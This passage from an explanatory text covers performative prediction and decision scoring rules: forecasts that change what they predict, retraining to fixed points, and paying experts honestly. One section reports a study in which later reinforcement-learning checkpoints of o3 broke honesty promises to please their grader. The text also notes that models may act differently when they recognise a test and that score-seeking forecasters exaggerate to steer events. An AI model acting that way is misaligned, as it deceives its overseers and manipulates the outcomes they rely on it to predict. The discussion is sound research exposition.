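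The principal can also score the forecast against something settled before the report. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, studies how to pay advisers whose reports are supposed to influence a decision. The paper uses the term *label* for whatever the principal scores them against. Proper scoring works if the label is *action-neutral*, meaning that its probabilities do not depend on the adviser's report. The crowdfunding website could survey likely backers, seal the results, and then ask the forecaster what share of those surveyed said they would pledge. Publishing the forecast cannot change the sealed answers, so the forecaster has a reason to predict them honestly. But the survey may be a poor guide to whether the campaign succeeds.

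A label is also action-neutral if the principal decides before reading the report, though the report then comes too late to help with that decision. The label is not action-neutral if the principal follows the advice and sees only the result of the chosen action.

Influence over the label can be a problem even when nobody can influence the event. Suppose a committee that has read the forecast judges whether a project succeeded. If an honest forecast would be 50%, but a forecast of 60% makes the committee 10 points more likely to declare success, the higher forecast improves the expected Brier score by 0.01. Della Penna proves that if an adviser's report, or a bias in the evaluation, can shift the label's probabilities by at most e, the advantage of honesty shrinks by at most 2e times the range of possible scores. The Brier score has a range of 1, and a ten-point misreport normally worsens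 the expected score by 0.01, so e must be below half a percentage point for the proof to guarantee that such a misreport scores worse than honesty. The company can get much closer to meeting this condition by choosing a committee that has not seen the forecast.

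## Choosing a forecast while taking the world as given

A side incentive affects a report only if the way the report is chosen takes the forecaster's influence into account. In the crowdfunding example, the forecaster who reports 65% instead of 60% has compared what each report would earn after backers react to it. A forecaster who treats the campaign's chances as fixed and picks the report that best fits them has no reason to exaggerate, even though the report still influences backers.

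### Performative stability

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) made this idea exact in *Performative Prediction*. They call a choice *performatively stable* if it is the best response to the world that it produces, with that world held fixed. For a forecast p*, this means

S(p*, f(p*)) ≥ S(p, f(p*)) for every report p.

Performative stability compares S(p*, f(p*)) with S(p, f(p*)), holding the event's probability at f(p*) whatever the alternative report p. Performative optimality instead compares S(p*, f(p*)) with S(p, f(p)), so the event's probability changes with the report.

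Under a strictly proper rule, if an event has probability f(p*), only the report f(p*) gets the best expected score. A forecast p* is therefore stable exactly when p* = f(p*), meaning it is a fixed point of f. In the crowdfunding example with a = 0.25, a report of 60% is stable. A report of 65% makes the true probability 61.25%, and a report of 61.25% would have a better expected score at that probability, so 65% is not stable.

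### Retraining on the latest outcomes

A forecaster can find a stable forecast without knowing how the audience reacts. The simplest method is to publish a forecast, record what happens, fit a new forecast to those records and publish that. With enough data and a strictly proper rule, each new forecast equals the probability that the previous one produced, so

p(next) = f(p).

If the crowdfunding forecaster starts at 100%, the next forecasts are 70%, 62.5% and about 60.6%. Each forecast is a quarter as far from 60% as the previous one because the response has a slope of 0.25.

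Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version for models with many parameters, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates. Retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the model or the data. For a yes-or-no forecast under the Brier score, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the steepest slope of f, so the condition holds when this slope is below 1.

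If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. This happens with the school that tutors students whose forecast chance of graduating is below 60%. A forecast of 50% leads to tutoring, and 80% of the students graduate. The retrained forecast is 80%, so the school stops tutoring and 50% graduate. The forecasts alternate between 50% and 80% forever. Each fits last year's students perfectly but is 30 points wrong about this year's. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the model alternates between 1 and 0.

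A stable model can also be inaccurate if it is too simple. For example, a model that gives every campaign the same forecast is stable if that forecast matches the average success rate it produces, even though it may be wrong about almost every individual campaign. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the convergence theorem doesn't require the model to be able to represent the truth.

### Small steps that ignore the effect on the outcome

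Developers usually adjust a model in small steps instead of refitting it completely. Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which the score improves fastest. After an outcome y, the slope of the Brier score with respect to the report is 2(y − p), so the step moves the forecast towards what happened. On average, the slope is

2(f(p) − p).

This is zero at a fixed point. The full slope of the expected score, derived earlier for the crowdfunding example, has an extra term, a(2p − 1), which is the forecaster's gain from changing the event's probability. That term is missing here because the calculation treats the recorded outcome as fixed, even though a different report might have led to a different outcome. With a = 0.25, these steps settle at 60%, while steps along the full slope continue to 65%.

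Oesterheld and colleagues call this a *stop-gradient*, after a machine-learning software command that treats a quantity as constant in a calculation. They prove that small steps from nearby starting points converge to a fixed point if the audience's response at that point is weak enough. For a yes-or-no event, any slope below 1 is enough, even a steeply negative one, so small steps can converge in cases where full retraining overshoots.

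A forecaster trained on the Brier score may report honestly or exaggerate, depending on the training method. Suppose a reinforcement-learning system tries reports of 60% and 65% on many campaigns and repeats whichever scores better. Each report's average score includes its effect on backers, so the system learns to report 65%. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that policy gradients, a standard family of reinforcement-learning methods, would lead to performatively optimal reports for this reason.

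### Regret and small traders

Learning algorithms are often designed to achieve low *regret*, the amount by which a rival would have outscored the forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rival who knows each event's true probability, but not its outcome, and who is scored on the same events as the forecaster. In the crowdfunding example, a forecaster who always reports 65% has a regret of 0.0014 per campaign, because the rival would report the true probability, 61.25%. A forecaster who always reports 60% has no regret, because the rival would report 60% too. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for strictly proper rules and under some continuity and boundedness conditions, average regret tends to zero exactly when the average error does. Even then, the forecasts need not converge and can move between several fixed points.

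The definition of regret affects what an algorithm learns. Jagadeesan and colleagues let the rival's reports have their own effect on the world. By that measure, the forecaster who reports 60% has a regret of about 0.0013 per campaign, because a rival could have reported 65% and attracted more backers. An algorithm that minimizes this kind of regret learns to exaggerate.

Markets can also lead to fixed points if each trader has little influence. In a model by Oesterheld and colleagues, traders submit reports at the same time, the public forecast is a weighted average of those reports, and a proper scoring rule scores each trader. A trader with weight w has only w times as much influence as a lone forecaster, but receives the full penalty for an inaccurate report. Under the Brier score, each trader's error is therefore at most wL/2, where L is the steepest slope of the audience's response.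 With a = 0.25, a lone forecaster reports 65%, ten equal traders report about 60.3%, and a hundred report about 60.03%.

One large trader can make the public forecast less accurate. If a single trader has half the weight and many tiny traders share the rest, the large trader reports 61.7% and the small traders report 60.2%, which is the campaign's true chance. The public forecast is then 61.0%. Readers would get a more accurate forecast from the small traders' reports than from the price, but if everyone used those reports, they would become the ones that influence backers. The result also covers only influence through the price. A small trader who can sabotage the campaign still has a stake in its outcome.

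### Three accurate forecasts of a bank run

In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, there are several fixed points. If the newspaper publishes a probability p of a run, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate once published. Between 10% and 60%, the true probability is lower than the forecast, so retraining lowers the next forecast. Between 60% and 90%, the true probability is higher than the forecast, so retraining raises the next one.

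| Rounds of retraining | Starting at 55% | Starting at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 65% |
| 5 | 45% | 72% |
| 10 | 22% | 83% |
| 15 | 10% | 89% |

The forecasts 10%, 60% and 90% are all stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, but retraining stays at 60% only if it starts exactly there. The slope of f at 60% is about 1.2, so an error of one percentage point grows to about 1.2 points in the next round. At 10% and 90%, the slopes are 0.4 and 0.64, so small errors shrink toward zero. Small gradient steps move the forecast in the same directions as retraining.

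A forecaster who maximizes the expected score and can choose among the three fixed points also avoids 60%, because 60% lies between the other two and any strictly proper rule gives at least one of them a higher expected score. Under the Brier score, the expected score for an honest forecast is −0.24 at 60% and −0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the forecaster is indifferent between a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably fail.

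The forecaster can score even higher with an inaccurate report. Under the Brier score, the best report is a 100% chance of a run, which raises the true probability to 94.6% and has an expected score of −0.054. Under the logarithmic score, it is about 97%. Either rule therefore rewards the newspaper's forecaster for helping to cause the run, whatever the earlier forecasts were. By contrast, a forecaster who starts at 55% and retrains ends at 10%.

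### Honest forecasts that do harm

A forecaster who starts at 65% and retrains honestly still ends up predicting a 90% chance of a run. The forecast is a major cause of the run, even though nobody has steered the bank towards failure. A ten-point difference between two early forecasts, perhaps due to a few unusual records, can determine whether the bank survives.

A bonus can't solve this. If the principal pays an extra 1 whenever the bank survives, a score-maximizer choosing among the three fixed points prefers 10%, which is now worth 0.81, compared with 0.01 for 90%. But a forecaster who takes the world as given regards the chance of the bonus as fixed, so the bonus has no effect on the report. Taking the world as given removes the incentive to manipulate, but it also prevents the principal from paying the forecaster to choose the better fixed point.

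The principal has to choose the fixed point some other way, for instance by starting the forecasts below 60%. That requires knowing roughly where the fixed points are. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using forecasters that take the world as given only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable. If the slope of the response is below 1 everywhere, there is only one fixed point, but it may not be desirable.

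Conditional forecasts avoid the problem when their target is fixed. Boeken and colleagues show that estimates of these forecasts then stay the same when the model is repeatedly retrained. But if the government in their Covid example always orders social distancing, retraining provides no new evidence about what would happen without it.

### How training can bring the incentive back

A model trained with gradient steps that ignore its influence on the outcome may still use that influence. Hudson lists four ways this could happen. The model may search through possible reports and choose the one with the highest expected score. Something other than gradient steps, such as economic competition, may select for models that score well. A model trained only on historical data may behave differently once it learns that its forecasts can change events. Finally, developers may build powerful models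 by a method that doesn't rely on gradients.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested the effect of selection on very small learning systems. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* if the system behaves as though it were absent, even though acting on it would improve the system's performance. In one test, a system repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, and was penalized by the squared error. Predicting more than 0.5 for one number made the other exactly zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of zero raised the expected penalty in the current round by about 0.25 but made the next round easier to predict.

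Systems trained by ordinary gradient steps almost never learned to make the false prediction. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often made the false prediction, although the penalty formula had not changed. A learner that had made its later predictions easier scored better than the others, so it was more likely to be copied.

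A similar test used a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. An agent trained to maximize only the current round's reward should never cooperate, and agents trained with plain gradient methods behaved as intended. But agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that cooperates has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so Q-learning credits the reward from the earlier move to the current one. Rewarding an agent only for the current round is therefore not enough to make it ignore the future if training credits its current action with the effects of earlier ones.

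Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner made the next round easier, another usually benefited. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its normal level in both tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Moving the learners did not work well in a simulated news service, where recommending an article increased readers' interest in its topic and could drive other readers away. In that simulation, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed the readers faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. Because the simulation's rules guaranteed that readers would change, the experiment shows that selection can speed up such changes but does not measure how often real services cause them.

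More recent evidence comes from large language models that reason about their own rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents, which gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards and what another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants.

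In one test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use, while their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. The size of the trend varied between evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

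None of these tasks involved forecasting an event that the model could influence. They are relevant because a forecaster that aims for a high score will look for reports that change the event, even if its training never rewarded this. The results make it less safe to assume that a model trained by reinforcement learning will simply try to be accurate.

### Training on questions that have already been resolved

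Developers can train an AI forecaster on old questions while hiding the answers from it. As with the sealed survey answers, the report can't change these outcomes, so the forecaster has no incentive to choose a report for its effect on the outcome. This holds for reinforcement learning and population-based training as well as for gradient steps, because trying different reports can't reveal any influence.

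Resolved questions can't show what the model will do when its reports start to affect outcomes. In training, a model that tries to be accurate and a model that tries to score well give the same answers, because honest reports earn the highest expected score on every question. On the bank-run question, the first might report 10% or 90%, and the second would report 100%. A third model, which would fit the training data equally well, might ignore its readers and report the chance of a run if the newspaper published nothing. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about reward-seeking in general. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, behaviour alone does not reveal whether the model is following the grader or the developer.

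The developer can test for this by giving the model new questions with a stated response function and checking whether it exaggerates. But a model that recognizes the test might behave differently. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt.

The protection also weakens once the model is in use. If the developer later trains it on questions that people resolved after reading its forecasts, this becomes repeated retraining, which may lead to a harmful fixed point. If the developer keeps whichever model scores best on live questions, the selection directly rewards influence. Suppose two models forecast separate groups of crowdfunding campaigns, one always reporting 60% and the other reporting the score-maximizing figure. With a = 0.25, the exaggerating model's average lead reaches twice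 its standard error only after about 79,000 campaigns per model. With a = 0.5, it takes about 420. A developer who compares models on a few hundred live questions is therefore unlikely to select for exaggeration when influence is weak, but may well do so when it is strong.

### Beliefs that change the truth

Philosophers have studied the same problem for beliefs instead of published reports. *Epistemic decision theory* treats beliefs somewhat like choices and evaluates them by their expected accuracy, often using the Brier score. Its supporters have used it to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and respond to evidence in the standard way. Most of this work assumed that a belief doesn't affect whether it is true, but Hilary Greaves dropped that assumption in 2013.

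In Greaves's best-known case, Emily walks through the Garden of Epistemic Imps and sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her degree of belief that there is a child on the grass is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. Emily knows this and has to form beliefs about all eleven children.

If Emily believes what she sees, x is 1 and each of the ten children has a 50% chance of coming out. She does best to believe exactly that, which gives an expected Brier loss of 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in total. If she becomes certain that there is no child on the grass, she loses 1 on that question, but all ten children will then come out, and she can predict this with certainty and lose nothing. The false belief reduces her total expected loss from 2.5 to 1.

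With n children in the summerhouse, the total expected loss is

1 + (n/4 − 1)(2x − x²).

The last factor rises from 0 to 1 as x does. With fewer than four children, Emily does best to believe what she sees. With exactly four, every value of x gives the same total, and with more than four, she does best to deny it completely.

Most people would say that Emily is irrational to deny what she plainly sees, however much it improves her other beliefs. Greaves found that one version of causal epistemic decision theory, which judges a belief by its effects, handles most puzzle cases well, but not this one, because Emily's belief causes the children to come out. Greaves concluded that no such theory seemed able to give the intuitive answer in cases like this.

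Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein reply that the argument confuses a state of belief with the act of adopting it. They judge an act by whether it changes the world for the better, and a belief by whether it fits the world as it is. Adopting the false belief may be useful for Emily, just as taking a pill that improved her memory would be. But they argue that rational belief depends on comparing states. With the child on the grass, certainty that the child is there fits the facts better than denial does, so Emily should believe what she sees.

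James Joyce, who helped to found the accuracy-based approach, also denies that it justifies such trades. For Joyce, degrees of belief are estimates of what is true, not a means of bringing about accuracy elsewhere. Emily's evidence makes zero a terrible estimate of whether the child is there. Carr (2019) agrees that the standard accuracy arguments need a theory in which beliefs are not judged by their consequences, but considers this a real problem for the way philosophers usually present those arguments. If accuracy matters because it is valuable, its defenders have to explain why people should not give up a little accuracy to gain more.

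These replies all hold the world fixed when comparing beliefs, much as performative stability does when comparing reports. They give a plausible account of what an honest forecaster would believe. But they can't assure a principal that the forecaster will report honestly, because reporting is an act, and a forecaster paid the total score earns more by denying that the child is there.

### Adding up scores over linked questions

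In the Imps case, Emily has an incentive to lie only because she receives the sum of the scores on all eleven questions. Her belief about the child on the grass has no effect on whether that child is there. If each question had its own forecaster, the Brier score would reward honesty on every one.

Similarly, suppose a company's consultant forecasts whether a factory will run short of a component and whether it will fill each of ten orders. The consultant knows that no shortage is coming, but each order has a 50% chance of failing for other reasons. If the consultant predicts a shortage with certainty, the managers cancel all ten orders. The consultant then loses 1 on the shortage question but avoids an expected loss of 2.5 on the orders by correctly predicting that the factory will fill none of them.

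A test that varies the shortage forecast at random and checks whether shortages become more common would show no effect. The company has to check the outcomes of every question it pays the same forecaster to answer. This includes later questions, since a false forecast today can make next month's events easier to predict, as in Krueger and colleagues' test with two random numbers.

Giving the shortage question more weight helps, but doesn't always make the forecast completely honest. In the Imps case, a weight above 2.5 on the child on the grass is enough, because the other ten chances start at exactly 50%, where a small change barely affects the expected score. If they started at 70%, a small lie that raised them would increase the expected score for the same reason as a small exaggeration in the crowdfunding example, and the best report would still be slightly false at any finite weight.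 The company can remove the incentive to lie by paying one consultant only for the shortage forecast and another only for the orders, as long as they don't share their rewards.

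## One expert whose forecast decides the action

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an expert how likely a second shop is to make a profit within a year at each of two sites. The chance is 50% at site A and 25% at site B, and the expert knows both figures. The shopkeeper follows the *max decision rule*, which means opening at the site with the higher forecast. The shopkeeper can then check only the forecast for that site, and pays the expert according to its score.

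Each forecast is conditional and has a fixed target, because the expert can influence the result only through the shopkeeper's choice. But the expert's report also determines which of the two forecasts is scored.

### Talking down the better site

The two chances come from an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who appear to have been the first to point out this problem, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They pay the expert the logarithmic score plus 1, so a perfect forecast earns 1. With natural logarithms, an honest report leads the shopkeeper to site A and earns the expert an average of

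1 + ln 0.5 = 0.307.

If the expert instead gives site A a 20% chance and tells the truth about site B, the shopkeeper opens at B. The expert then earns an average of

1 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = 0.438.

Othman and Sandholm report 0.7 and 0.756 because they use base-10 logarithms, which make every penalty smaller by the same factor. The Brier score also rewards the lie. Boeken and colleagues calculate that an honest forecast scores −0.25 and the lie about −0.19.

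The expert gains G(0.25) − G(0.5) from the lie, the same amount as from sabotaging site A until its chance fell to 25%. But lying is much easier than sabotage, and the shopkeeper can't detect it from any outcome, because the only forecast the shopkeeper can check is the 25% for site B, which is accurate. An expert who did this for many clients would have a perfectly calibrated record, while the clients' shops would fail three times in four instead of half the time.

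### Why no payment secures honesty about both sites

A more elaborate score could use both forecasts. Othman and Sandholm proved that no such score can make honesty strictly best for both sites if the decision rule is *deterministic*, meaning that the same report always leads to the same action.

To see why, take any three possible forecasts for each site, such as 20%, 40% and 60%. They combine into nine possible reports. The decision rule assigns each report to one of the two sites, so at least five reports must lead to the same site, say A. There are only three forecasts for A, so two of those five reports, R and R′, must contain the same forecast for A and different forecasts for B.

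Strict honesty requires that reporting R earn more on average than reporting R′ if R is the truth, and less if R′ is the truth. But both reports lead to site A, and A's chance of a profit is the same whichever is true. Each report's average payment is therefore also the same in both cases, so the two requirements contradict each other.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that a principal can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest about every action by sometimes choosing at random, as some decision markets do. The shopkeeper would then occasionally have to open at a site known to be worse. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) considers a principal who designs the decision rule, and finds that the best rule for the principal makes the expert's reward improper.

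A shopkeeper who always wants the better site might still be able to use a *quasi-strictly proper* rule, which strictly rewards honesty about the chosen site and never rewards lying about the other one.

### The honest score must rise with the chance of success

Suppose the payment depends only on the forecast for the chosen site and on whether the shop makes a profit. Let q₁ be the better site's true chance of profit and q₂ the other's. An honest expert earns G(q₁) on average. An expert who understates the better site's chance so that the shop opens at the other, and tells the truth about the other, earns G(q₂) on average. To ensure that this lie never earns more than honesty, G(q₁) must be at least G(q₂) whenever q₁ is greater than q₂, which means G must never decrease as the chance of profit rises.

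No symmetric rule can satisfy this condition and still reward accuracy. Symmetry makes G(0) equal to G(1), so if G never decreases from 0 to 1, it must be constant, and the expert earns a fixed sum.

With any strictly convex G that never falls, the expert does best by sending the shopkeeper to the better site with an accurate forecast. If the report leads to a site with true chance q, the expert can earn at most G(q) on average, and only by forecasting that site honestly. G(q) is largest at the better site because a strictly convex function that never falls must always rise.

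The condition is the same one that makes a rule principal-aligned for yes-or-no events, so a reward that stops employees from sabotaging a launch also stops experts from understating the chances of a good option. The condition needs to hold only over the range of chances that can arise. If the shopkeeper knows that every site has at least a 50% chance, the ordinary Brier and logarithmic scores meet it, because G rises from 50% upwards in both.

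*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extends the method to principals with other aims. If the principal picks the action with the highest value of some strictly convex function h, using h as G gives a quasi-strictly proper rule. One of its examples is a principal who picks the action whose chance of success, q, is farthest from 50%. The matching function is (q − ½)², the Brier score's G plus a constant. The Brier score therefore suits a principal who wants the most predictable action, whether it is likely to succeed or to fail.

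### A quadratic rule that pays for success

Othman and Sandholm's solution is the Brier score with a bonus of 1 for success, whose G(q) = q² is strictly convex and never falls. The expert receives 1 − (1 − p)² if the shop makes a profit and −p² if it doesn't. In the example, an honest expert earns 0.5² = 0.25 on average. An expert who talks site A down to 20% earns only 0.25² = 0.0625 on average. One who talks site B up to 60% loses 0.06 on average, because the shopkeeper then chooses site B and the false forecast is scored.

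The expert can still lie about the rejected site without earning less. Reporting 50% for A and 10% for B earns the same 0.25 as a truthful report. If the lease on site A falls through, the shopkeeper has no good reason to trust the forecast for site B and should ask again, with a payment that depends on the new choice.

The rule also gives the expert little reason to choose carefully between options that are all unlikely to succeed, because q² is almost flat near zero. Suppose a drug company must pick one of two compounds, one with a 2% chance of working and the other with a 1% chance. An expert who recommends the worse one loses only 0.0003 in expected reward. With a bonus of 2 instead of 1, G becomes q² + q and the loss rises to 0.0103.

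All of this assumes that the principal follows the max decision rule. Suppose instead that the shopkeeper distrusts optimistic forecasts, rejects any site with a forecast above 45%, and opens at the remaining site with the highest forecast. If the expert honestly reports 50% for site A and 25% for site B, the shopkeeper opens at site B and the expert earns 0.0625. If the expert lowers the forecast for site A to 45%, the shopkeeper opens there and the expert earns 0.2475. The forecast is then false even for the chosen site. Boeken and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen under essentially any ordinary scoring rule if the principal might use any decision procedure. The shopkeeper should therefore tell the expert in advance how the forecasts will determine the choice, and then choose that way.

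### More than two outcomes

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows how badly an ordinary score can go wrong when the outcome is the size of a shop's profit. In a version of their example, a shop at site A is equally likely to make any of ten annual profits, from £10,000 to £100,000 in steps of £10,000. A shop at site B is certain to make £10,000. Site A is better on average and can never do worse than site B.

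Suppose the shopkeeper uses Brier's original formula, with 1 added so that a perfect forecast earns 1. An honest forecast earns 0.1 on average for site A and 1 for site B, so the expert recommends site B. If site A had m equally likely profits instead of ten, an honest forecast for it would earn 1/m on average, so the more ways a good site can turn out, the less the expert earns by recommending it.

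Chen and Kash's answer is to give each outcome a utility u, a number for how much the principal values it, and to score only the forecast of expected utility. If the expert's forecast implies an expected utility of U, the payment is

2Uu − U².

If the expert reports U and the true expected utility is μ, the average payment is μ² − (U − μ)². If utilities are never negative, the expert maximizes this payment by recommending the action with the highest μ and reporting that μ accurately. For a yes-or-no outcome with utilities of 1 and 0, this is the quadratic rule again.

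With three or more outcomes, the general rule is not quasi-strictly proper, although Chen and Kash describe it that way. Two forecasts with the same expected utility always earn the same payment, so the expert can replace one with the other. For example, an expert who recommends Site A, whose average profit is £55,000, could forecast an even chance of £10,000 or £100,000 and earn just as much as by telling the truth.

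Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other formula does better. If a rule always makes it optimal for the expert to recommend the best action, it can strictly reward honesty only about the recommendation and its expected utility.

Suppose two sites have the same expected utility, but an honest expert gets a higher expected score by recommending the first. If the second site is then improved by a small enough amount, the expert still gets a higher expected score by recommending the first, which is now the worse site. To prevent this, the expected score for an honest forecast must depend only on the forecast's expected utility. The same must be true under an aligned rule when a forecaster can bring about any probabilities.

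Second, G is therefore level across all those forecasts. Reports along a level stretch of G share a tangent, so they earn the same on average whichever of them is true. An expert can swap one for another at no cost, provided that the false one doesn't rule out something that could happen. (The theorem leaves out the extreme cases in which the best or worst outcome is certain.)

The shopkeeper therefore can't pay the expert in a way that ensures an honest estimate of how much profits will vary, even though that estimate would help in deciding how much to borrow. If a bad year would bankrupt the business, the shopkeeper can give that outcome a very low utility so that the expert's recommendation accounts for the danger, but the report will still contain only one reliable number.

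The restriction doesn't apply to questions that the choice of site cannot affect. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow the principal to hold private evidence, such as a sealed survey of local shoppers, and show that the principal can add an ordinary Brier score for predicting it without harming the recommendation. Sometimes the principal can also learn from such evidence what every option would have been worth. For example, the value of each site might depend only on where the council builds a new station. Once the council decides, the shopkeeper can pay the expert according to the value of the recommended site, whether or not the shop is there. Della Penna shows that this makes the best recommendation optimal for the expert.

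### Selling the expert shares

Every rule that satisfies Oesterheld and Conitzer's conditions amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. A share pays a fixed amount for each unit of the principal's utility. An expert who owns one wants the project to do well, so they recommend the best action. If the principal sells shares at a rising price, the number the expert buys also shows how well they expect the project to do.

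The quadratic rule works like an offer to sell the expert shares that each pay £1,000 if the new shop makes a profit and nothing otherwise. The expert can buy any amount, including fractions of a share. The price starts at zero and rises steadily as they buy, reaching £500 per share once they own one share and £1,000 once they own two.

An expert who recommends site A values a share at £500 and buys one share, at which point the price reaches £500. The expert pays an average price of £250, and so gains £750 if the shop makes a profit and loses £250 if it doesn't. These are the payments for a forecast of 50%, which in thousands of pounds are 1 − 0.5² and −0.5². The expert expects to gain £250. If the expert recommends site B instead, a share is worth only £250, so the expert buys half a share for £62.50 and expects to gain £62.50.

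The principal can choose almost any rising price schedule, but it must be the same for every action. If shares were cheaper for site B, the expert might recommend B for the discount. The expert must also never own a negative number of shares, since the expert would then gain from the shop doing badly and have a reason to recommend the worst site.

The principal can also give away some shares at the start. The larger bonus for the drug company includes one free share, which gives the expert a reason to care even about options that are unlikely to succeed. If the principal sells no further shares, the expert receives a fixed percentage of the profit. This is enough to get the best recommendation, but it gives the expert no reason to forecast the profit accurately.

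### Principals who dislike variance

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the principal wants the highest expected utility. Chen and colleagues ask which other preferences a principal can pay an expert to serve. The expert's best expected score is always a convex function of the outcome's probabilities, for the same reason that G is. A payment rule that secures the best recommendation therefore exists exactly when some convex function ranks the possible outcome distributions as the principal does (apart from a technical condition at the edges).

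Expected utility meets this condition, but a shopkeeper's preferences violate it if she would rather toss a coin between two sites than open at either for certain. The expected score from the coin toss is the average of the two sites' expected scores, so it can't be higher than both, and no payment makes the coin toss the expert's best recommendation.

The condition also allows some preferences that go beyond expected utility. Suppose the shopkeeper ranks sites by average profit minus λ times the variance, where λ measures the dislike of variance. The matching payment is

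x − λ(x − m)²,

where x is the actual profit and m is the expert's forecast of it. The expert does best to report the true mean, and the expected payment is then the mean minus λ times the variance. The squared-error penalty, which pushes experts towards predictable options, is exactly what this shopkeeper wants.

Few principals should want to value an action by its mean profit minus λ times the variance. Measured in thousands of pounds, the profits at the first site in the ten-outcome example have a mean of 55 and a variance of 825. With λ = 0.1, that site is worth −27.5 to the shopkeeper, while the site with a certain profit of £10,000 is worth 10. The shopkeeper would therefore choose the second site, even though it can never do better than the first.

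Chen and colleagues also show that if a *strictly* convex function represents the principal's preferences, a payment rule can elicit the whole forecast for the recommended action. With three or more outcomes, a principal who maximizes expected utility has no such function, so getting the whole forecast this way would require a principal who cares about the spread of outcomes for its own sake.

### Adding a small reward for accuracy

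Boeken and colleagues found another way to elicit the whole forecast for the chosen action. Suppose the principal knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ. With utilities and an ordinary strictly proper score S′ both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the principal pays

utility + Δ · S′.

An expert who recommends a worse action loses more than Δ in expected utility and can gain at most Δ from the accuracy score, so the expert recommends the best action. Once the shopkeeper has taken it, the accuracy score is the only part of the payment that still depends on the forecast, so the expert does best to report every probability honestly.

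In the ten-outcome example, let a profit of £100,000 have a utility of 1. The expected utility is 0.55 for the uncertain site and 0.10 for the certain one, so a Δ of 0.4 is small enough. On a scale from 0 to 1, the honest Brier scores are 0.55 for the uncertain site and 1 for the certain one. The expert expects to earn 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.77 by recommending the uncertain site and 0.10 + 0.4 = 0.50 by recommending the certain one.

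This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, which covers rules that must work whatever the expert believes. The first step of their proof compares two sites with the same expected utility and then makes one very slightly better. A principal who knows that the sites differ by more than Δ has ruled out such cases. The shopkeeper's rule fails if the second site is certain to make £50,000. The expert then earns 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.90 by recommending it, and the shopkeeper loses £5,000 a year on average.

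Boeken and colleagues suggest that a principal can assume a gap when deciding whether to take a high-risk, high-reward action, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. This is plausible if the action is likely to turn out either much better or much worse than doing nothing. It is less plausible for two similar shops on the same street.

A principal who is unsure of the gap can still limit the loss. The accuracy score can never outweigh a loss of more than Δ in expected utility, so the recommended action is always within Δ of the best. With Δ = 0.01, the shopkeeper loses at most £1,000 a year on average.

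But a small Δ gives the expert little reason to be accurate. Suppose the shopkeeper wants the expert to lose £10 for wrongly moving ten percentage points of probability from one profit level to another. With Δ = 0.2, the shopkeeper must multiply the whole payment by £5,000, which gives the expert 5% of the shop's annual profit as well as the accuracy score. With Δ = 0.01, the multiplier is £100,000, and the expert receives the entire profit. The shopkeeper could recover the money by charging a fee in advance, but would then be selling the expert the business, much as McCarthy imagined for the contractor.

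### The cost of stating a utility function

If the outcome is yes-or-no and the actions cost the same, the principal only has to say which outcome is better. With more outcomes, or with actions that differ in cost, the principal must assign numerical values to the outcomes and costs before hearing the expert's advice. An expert paid according to the wrong values will recommend the wrong action.

Suppose a profitable year is worth 1 to the shopkeeper, and rent at site B costs 0.1 more than at site A. If the chances of a profit are 50% at A and 55% at B, site A is worth 0.50 and site B 0.45. An expert paid by the quadratic rule for profit alone still prefers site B. The shopkeeper can fix this by subtracting the extra rent from the utility of both outcomes at B, and adding the same constant to every utility so that none is negative.

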